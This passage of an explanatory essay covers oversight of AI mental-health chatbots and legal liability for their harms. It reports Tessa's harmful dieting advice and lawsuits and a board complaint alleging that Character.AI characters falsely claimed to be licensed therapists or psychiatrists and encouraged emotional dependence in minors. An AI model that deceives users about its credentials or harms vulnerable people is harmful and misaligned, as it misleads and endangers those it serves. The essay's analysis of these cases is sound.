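The version in the trial behaved far better, but staff still had to intervene. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports 15 interventions over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 to correct replies such as medical advice. The 106 people assigned to Therabot sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff intervened about once for every thousand messages, or once for every four people. At the same rate, a service with 10,000 users would need about 2,600 interventions over a similar period. It might well need more, because the trial excluded applicants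 on the grounds of suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis.

How much of Therabot's success is due to the AI depends on the result in question. After four weeks, scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire had fallen by 6.1 points among Therabot users and 2.6 points among people on the waiting list. Staff contacted at most 28 of the 106 users, so their interventions probably explain little of that average difference. Knowing that a researcher was reading their messages may have helped some users or made them more guarded, and the trial can't separate that effect from the chatbot's.

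The safety record, however, depended on both the chatbot and the staff. The trial doesn't show what would have happened to the people in those 15 cases if nobody had been reading. A company that cites Therabot's results to sell an unmonitored chatbot leaves out the monitoring, which was part of the treatment tested.

In August 2026, the newspaper Valley News reported that Therabot was still available only in approved research studies. Two of its creators have founded a company to release it eventually, with monitoring of safety and outcomes, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

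In *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies and found that most reported no human monitoring while people were using the tool. They think checking every interaction, as the Therabot team did, is unlikely to scale, and they favour software that picks out conversations for people to read.

### Tessa

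Tessa, a chatbot designed to help prevent eating disorders, shows how a tool can go wrong when nobody regularly checks it. Researchers built it with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. The version they tested could only give answers that people had written in advance. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, thought AI wasn't ready for this group of users.

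A company called Cass ran Tessa for the charity. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass upgraded its system in 2022 and added a feature that used generative AI to compose new answers. Cass's chief executive said the charity's contract covered the change. The charity's chief executive said that nobody had told the charity about it and that the charity would never have agreed.

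In October 2022, the head of another eating disorders organisation complained that Tessa was urging her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. The charity passed on her screenshots, and that wording soon disappeared. Cass said the wording came from the prewritten script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied this. Cass also said that another unsuitable answer, from the generative feature, appeared in early 2023 and that the company dealt with it at once. The charity's chief executive said she didn't know which incident Cass meant.

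Meanwhile the charity was closing its human helpline, which tens of thousands of people contacted each year, and directing people to Tessa. In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried the chatbot. It recommended losing one to two pounds a week and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Such advice is common in diet magazines but can worsen an eating disorder. The charity took Tessa down within 24 hours of receiving her screenshots.

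The charity acted quickly once it decided to act, but seven months had passed since the first complaint. By Cass's account, people had responded to each earlier problem by fixing the answer in question. Nobody seems to have asked whether the chatbot as a whole still worked as its designers intended until an outsider forced the question on social media.

### What a clinic has to arrange

A clinic that buys a between-session tool lacks the engineers and data to copy Grow's three layers, but it can settle five things before the first client logs in.

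Oversight needs a named person responsible for the tool, with a deputy and paid hours for the work. The charity, the researchers and Cass each knew something about Tessa that the others didn't. In a clinic, therapists will notice odd replies one at a time, so somebody has to collect their reports along with clients' complaints and notices from the developer. Each therapist should still decide whether her own client keeps using the tool.

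The clinic also has to decide how fast someone will respond to an alert, especially at night. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot by the company Spring Health in which clinicians reviewed every alert within two hours. Over two weeks, 10 of the 125 participants triggered an alert, and none of them needed a phone call. The pilot had excluded people with recent suicidal thoughts. Even at that rate, a clinic with 500 users could expect about 40 alerts a fortnight, or about three a day, some of them at night.

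A small clinic may not be able to staff that. It could share an on-call service with other clinics, close the chat overnight, or tell clients that nobody will read their messages before morning. In *Study protocol of a randomized controlled superiority trial*, participants in an online treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder learn at the start that therapists log in every Monday, Wednesday and Friday and answer messages within 48 hours on working days. Clinics could be equally clear about response times, though two days is far too slow for a suicidal message.

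Alerts also create work during the day. *A Clinical AI-Based System (MoodMon) for Affective Disorders* describes software that monitored psychiatric patients for mood changes. Over 16 months, its alerts led directly or indirectly to 61% of all contacts between patients and psychiatrists. To prevent alert fatigue, the system withheld any repeat alert within five days of the first. That rule may suit slow changes in mood, but it would be dangerous for a chatbot, because a client's second message about suicide may be more serious than the first.

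An alert procedure that has never handled a real alert may not work. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot of group therapy with a chatbot, therapists could monitor the exchanges and receive alerts about harmful content, but the system never sent one. A clinic could test its procedure by having a staff member type an invented crisis into the tool early on a Sunday morning and timing how long it takes for someone to call.

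Someone at the clinic must be able to stop the tool for everyone without asking the vendor first, and the named person should have that power. The clinic should write down in advance what would justify stopping the tool, such as one missed disclosure of suicidal intent or two similar complaints. It should also plan what clients will get instead. When Tessa went offline, the charity was already closing the helpline that might have replaced it.

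Incident records let the clinic work out afterwards who was affected. Gizmodo reported that outsiders had no way to tell how many of Tessa's 2,500 users had received harmful advice. The clinic has to decide what counts as an incident before it can keep such records. None of the 21 studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed defined an adverse event for a chatbot, and only two reported formal monitoring of such events. Olisaeloka and colleagues count the 13 corrected replies in the Therabot trial as adverse events, while *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* cites the same trial as having had none.

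A workable definition of an incident would include missed alerts, needless alerts, harmful or false advice, and any time the tool was unavailable when a client needed it. Each log entry should give the time, the version of the tool, who responded and what happened to the client. It can refer to the conversation in the client's file instead of copying it, so that the log doesn't become another store of confidential information.

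A general contract clause about updates isn't enough, as the dispute over Tessa shows. The developer should tell the named person before each change to the underlying model, the instructions, the alert thresholds or the memory, and the clinic should be free to delay the change or leave the contract. The clinic can then rerun a few saved conversations, such as one with a bereaved client who hears her mother's voice or one with a man who slowly reveals that he is taking too many pills, and compare the replies before and after the change. Maxwell exposed Tessa's fault with only a few questions, and someone at the charity could have asked them the same day if it had known about the upgrade.

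## Who answers for harm when a human was supposed to be in charge?

The incident log a clinic uses to correct its tool could also become evidence in a lawsuit. Suppose Dana had hurt herself that Sunday night, after the tool showed her a crisis number and sent an alert that nobody read until Monday. She could sue her counsellor, the clinic, the developer or all of them, and each could blame another. The developer designed the alert, the clinic had nobody reading alerts at the weekend, and the counsellor was the human in charge of Dana's care.

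### What a competent counsellor would have done

A client who sues a professional for negligence, often called malpractice, generally has to prove that the professional owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and so caused her harm. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent member of the profession would have done in the same circumstances. A bad outcome, such as a client's suicide, doesn't prove negligence, because it can happen even when the counsellor is excellent.

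Courts usually rely on other professionals to tell them what competent practice is. In the leading English case, *Bolam* (1957), a psychiatric patient broke bones during electroconvulsive therapy that his doctor gave without a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed then about whether to use one. The judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, and the jury found for the hospital. Counsellors have no settled practice for using AI that could guide a court, and no court appears to have decided a malpractice claim about a therapist's use of it.

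Suppose Dana's counsellor had followed the tool, treated her for depression and never addressed the drinking. "The software recommended it" would be a weak defence, because the court would ask whether a competent counsellor who had heard about the bereavement and the drinking would have accepted the plan. The counsellor could argue that an ordinary competent professional might have accepted it too, since trained physicians often accept planted errors in experiments. Dana's lawyer would reply that the standard is what professionals should do, which may be more than they commonly do. If the counsellor won, Dana might get no compensation from her, even though the advice was plainly wrong.

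In the original example, the counsellor rejected the diagnosis. If Dana later proved to be severely depressed, her file would show that the counsellor had overruled a correct diagnosis, and that decision would look worse than it did at the time. The counsellor's best protection would be a sentence written on the day of the decision, explaining why they thought it was grief.

A counsellor who never sees the AI's output may or may not be at fault, depending on why she didn't see it. If an alert sat in the portal for a week because she didn't log in, a court could well find that she fell below the standard of care. If the clinic had set the threshold so high that no alert reached her, she had nothing to act on, and Dana's claim would be against the clinic or the developer.

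Counsellors who use no AI are probably safe from liability for that choice for now. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "professional exigibility" to ask when a validated tool has become so established, accessible and well integrated into care that people can reasonably expect a professional to consider it. Courts occasionally require a practice before the profession does. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held two ophthalmologists liable for not giving a simple glaucoma test to a woman in her early thirties, although their profession didn't routinely test people that young. Few other courts have followed that decision. In therapy, the AI tool most likely to become expected is progress-monitoring software, since therapists are poor at noticing deterioration on their own.

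### Responsible on paper

Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026), in *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, argue from a European perspective that liability changes clinicians' behaviour long before anyone sues. Once a hospital presents a suicide-risk tool as validated, a psychiatrist takes a legal risk if she departs from it without writing down why, and also if she follows it and the patient comes to harm. She remains formally responsible, and the law transfers no power to the tool, but in practice she may defer to its score.

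Their evidence for this shift is indirect. In an Italian survey of 254 psychiatrists, most reported practising defensively under legal pressure, and younger, less experienced psychiatrists were more likely to do so. But the survey concerned legal pressure in general. Fear of a lawsuit could also lead a psychiatrist to go against the tool's rating, for instance by hospitalising a patient the software rates as low risk.

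Madeira and colleagues therefore think a human in the loop is not enough. They want clinicians to understand what the tool is for, check its output against the patient, and record their reasons for following or overriding it in high-stakes decisions such as discharge or compulsory admission. This is good practice, though busy clinicians can enter stock phrases as their reasons.

They also compare ways to allocate liability. If the law shielded clinicians who relied on validated tools, clinicians would have less reason to question an output that didn't fit the patient. If clinicians carried all the liability, developers and hospitals could impose opaque tools at little risk to themselves. A compensation fund could pay patients without proof of fault, but developers might then take less care.

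Madeira and colleagues prefer to divide responsibility according to who controlled the risk and could have prevented the harm. Developers would answer for design and testing. Organisations that deploy a tool would answer for choosing it, training staff and arranging escalation. Clinicians would answer for their judgement about the individual patient. This is a proposal, not existing law. Under it, the clinic would probably bear most of the blame for Dana's unread alert.

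A client seeking compensation would have to find out which of several parties had failed, when those parties hold most of the evidence. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes this easier when the software is defective, and the injured person need not prove fault. It covers medically recognised psychological harm and lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. Courts may also presume a defect if the company withholds that evidence or technical complexity makes proof too difficult. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It does not cover claims against a clinic that used a sound tool badly. The European Commission had proposed another directive to make such negligence claims easier, but in 2025 it listed the proposal for withdrawal.

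### Blaming the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a harsher version of the clinician's problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system often absorbs the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over it, while the technology and its makers escape blame. One example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where operators received much of the blame. A valve had stuck open, but the indicator in the control room showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close.

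A counsellor with no alert on her screen is in a similar position. She knows that the software has flagged nothing, but not whether her client is safe. However, Elish bases her argument on a few disasters, so it shows how blame can be misplaced but not how often. The operators also had to act quickly, whereas a counsellor can usually take a day to think about a treatment plan.

The Illinois Act is a good test of the argument because it leaves the professional with "full responsibility" for an AI tool's outputs and use of data. This is mostly fair for an AI scribe's notes, because the professional was in the room and can correct the draft. It is harder to defend for data. If the vendor secretly keeps recordings it promised to delete, she has no practical way to find out, but she is still responsible under the Act. An employee who had no say in choosing the vendor is in a position very close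 to the one Elish describes.

The Illinois rule has advantages. Clients know whom to hold responsible, and a counsellor in private practice has a strong reason to avoid careless vendors. "Full" responsibility also need not mean sole responsibility. Employers generally have to pay for harm their employees negligently cause at work, and the Act does not appear to stop a client from suing the developer. But many therapists are contractors, and a clinic may not have to pay for harm they cause. An employer also can't take a counsellor's place when the state disciplines her.

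### Sharing responsibility with the employer

California's SB 903, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have given employers duties of their own. *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a 1 July hearing, describes how the bill divided responsibility. Under the June draft, an employer that required or authorised a tool had to deploy it lawfully and direct its therapists to use it lawfully. The therapist had to use it in a clinically appropriate way. A therapist who chose the tool herself was responsible for both lawful and clinically appropriate use.

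Amendments in July kept the employer's duties but expanded the therapist's. She became responsible for the lawful as well as appropriate use of any tool, no matter who had chosen it, and for the people she supervised. Both she and her employer could therefore have been held responsible for the same unlawful use.

The final text, which GovBuddy reproduces, kept this arrangement and added a protection to the July version. No board could discipline a therapist under the bill for a violation that resulted solely from a feature outside her control, if her employer had "expressly or effectively required" the tool. The word "effectively" would have mattered because a clinic can call an AI scribe optional while booking so many clients that nobody has time to write notes by hand. The protection did not cover tools that an employer authorised but did not require. It also applied only to enforcement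 under the bill, so a client could still have sued the therapist for malpractice.

Someone would also have had to enforce the employer's duties. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) warns that the July version left unclear who would have jurisdiction over employers. The final text let the director of the state's consumer affairs department choose a board when jurisdiction was unclear, but licensing boards mainly deal with individual professionals.

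The board had received a few complaints about AI in therapy within the past year. One said a therapist had used AI to write notes after the client refused consent. Another said a therapist had accidentally pasted a client's identifying details into an AI tool, and a third alleged that a therapist had used AI to guide what they said during a session. The board reports these as complaints, not findings. If they are true, blaming the therapists would be fair because they controlled what went wrong. A client whose clinic had chosen an AI scribe that leaked data would find it harder to work out where to complain.

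### What has reached regulators and courts

The best-known legal cases involve chatbots with no clinician in charge. According to Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), families settled five lawsuits in January 2026 that blamed chatbots for contributing to young people's suicides and severe mental health crises. The defendants included Character Technologies, whose app Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters. The families alleged that the systems had no clinical escalation procedure, didn't verify ages, and didn't notify parents when minors said they intended to harm themselves. They also alleged that some features encouraged emotional dependence.

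The mother of Sewell Setzer III, a Florida teenager who died by suicide in 2024, filed one of the lawsuits. She alleged that a chatbot had falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead, including the claim that the app was a defective product. Judges at that stage assume the allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide what caused his death. The parties settled, so no trial will decide that question either.

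On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed a complaint against the same company for practising medicine without a licence. The board alleges that a character called "Emilie" said she was a licensed psychiatrist, gave a made-up Pennsylvania licence number and offered to carry out psychiatric assessments. Holland & Knight call it the first such action by a state medical board. The company maintains that its characters are fictional and points to its disclaimers. A complaint about unlicensed practice doesn't require proof of harm, so it avoids the dispute over causation that makes suicide cases so difficult. Holland & Knight's November 2026 account describes the complaint and the company's response, but no ruling.

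The union complaint about Kaiser Permanente's alleged triage algorithm is closer to ordinary clinical care. The Los Angeles Times' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) reports no finding by state regulators. The union represents staff whose work such software might replace, so there is reason to wait for a finding. If the allegation is true, the organisation should answer for the delay, because a therapist who meets a patient weeks later had no part in deciding how long that patient waited.

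Regulators can hold an organisation responsible without first finding a therapist to blame. In a 2023 case that was not about AI, California's Department of Managed Health Care found that Kaiser patients had faced long delays. Kaiser agreed to pay the department a $50 million fine and to invest $150 million in mental health services.

Companies might try to reduce their liability by having a clinician sign off on a chatbot's advice. Holland & Knight warn that this review may give little protection if it is nominal, comes too late or can't change the recommendation.

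Utah is trying to make any reduction in review depend on results. In a pilot with Nolla Health, whose AI scores photographs of acne and proposes prescriptions, physicians check every prescription at first, but only a sample of at least 10% by the last phase. To move to the next phase, the tool must agree with the physicians 95% of the time and miss none of the agreed "hard stops". The pilot agreement doesn't change the standard of care or shield anyone from malpractice claims. A physician can hardly answer for the details of a prescription she never saw, but she might have to justify relying on the sample.

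### When responsibility is fair

It is fair to hold a counsellor responsible for an AI output if she had a real chance to stop it. To have that chance, she needs to know what the tool is for, whom its makers tested it on and how it tends to fail. From January 2027, California's SB 503 will require developers of clinical decision-support tools to give such information to those who deploy them, according to Holland & Knight. A counsellor in private practice would receive it herself, but an employee may depend on her clinic to pass it on. The April version of another bill, AB 2575, would have required employers to give written notice to everyone who used or viewed a tool's output, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). Newsom vetoed the bill on the same day he vetoed SB 903.

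Checking also takes time. A counsellor with 25 sessions a week who spends five minutes checking each AI note needs about two hours a week, roughly half of what practitioners report saving with AI. If the clinic fills all the saved time with extra clients, it takes away the time she needs to check the notes.

A training certificate doesn't show that a reviewer will catch mistakes, since the physicians who accepted planted errors had been trained too. Practice on the particular tool's typical errors might prepare reviewers better, though that needs testing.

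The counsellor must also be allowed to reject an output or stop using the tool with one client, and she needs a practical alternative when she does. A right to refuse AI notes is of little use if the clinic's record system accepts no other kind.

An employer can still punish staff for refusing to follow a tool. Supporters of AB 2575 said in Capitol Weekly that staff face a "double bind", taking the blame if they follow a tool that is wrong and risking retaliation if they override it. The bill would have barred employers from punishing staff solely for overriding a tool or relying on it. The California Hospital Association objects in its *Bill Tracker* that a hospital could not have acted against a worker even when an override harmed a patient. Assembly member Liz Ortega, who wrote the bill, replied that staff would still have to meet the standard of care.

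The word "solely" supports her reading, since a hospital could still have disciplined someone for poor care. But it would also have let an employer defend itself by finding a second reason. Newsom thought the "solely based on" test was impractical, and doubted that the state's labour commissioner had the medical expertise to judge such disputes. He did sign SB 947, which gives staff some protection. From July 2027, employers cannot discipline or dismiss them based on software output alone, so a clinic presumably could not sack a counsellor just because a program rated them as overriding the AI too often.

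AB 2575 also dealt with Elish's problem. A defendant can sometimes escape liability by arguing that someone else's later mistake was a superseding cause, meaning one significant enough to break the link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. According to CalMatters, California law already stops those who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that a clinician should have overridden it. AB 2575 would have removed that defense for the makers and deployers of clinical decision-support tools, while leaving clinicians liable for their own mistakes. The objections that Holland & Knight report from the veto message concern the bill's retaliation rule, so a narrower bill could revive the liability provision.

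Until the law changes, a counsellor can ask her employer to put in writing who is responsible for what before she starts using a tool. The agreement should specify who monitors the alerts at weekends, how much time she has for review and what happens if she rejects an output. If the clinic allows one minute for each note, it should accept responsibility for the errors a one-minute check will miss.
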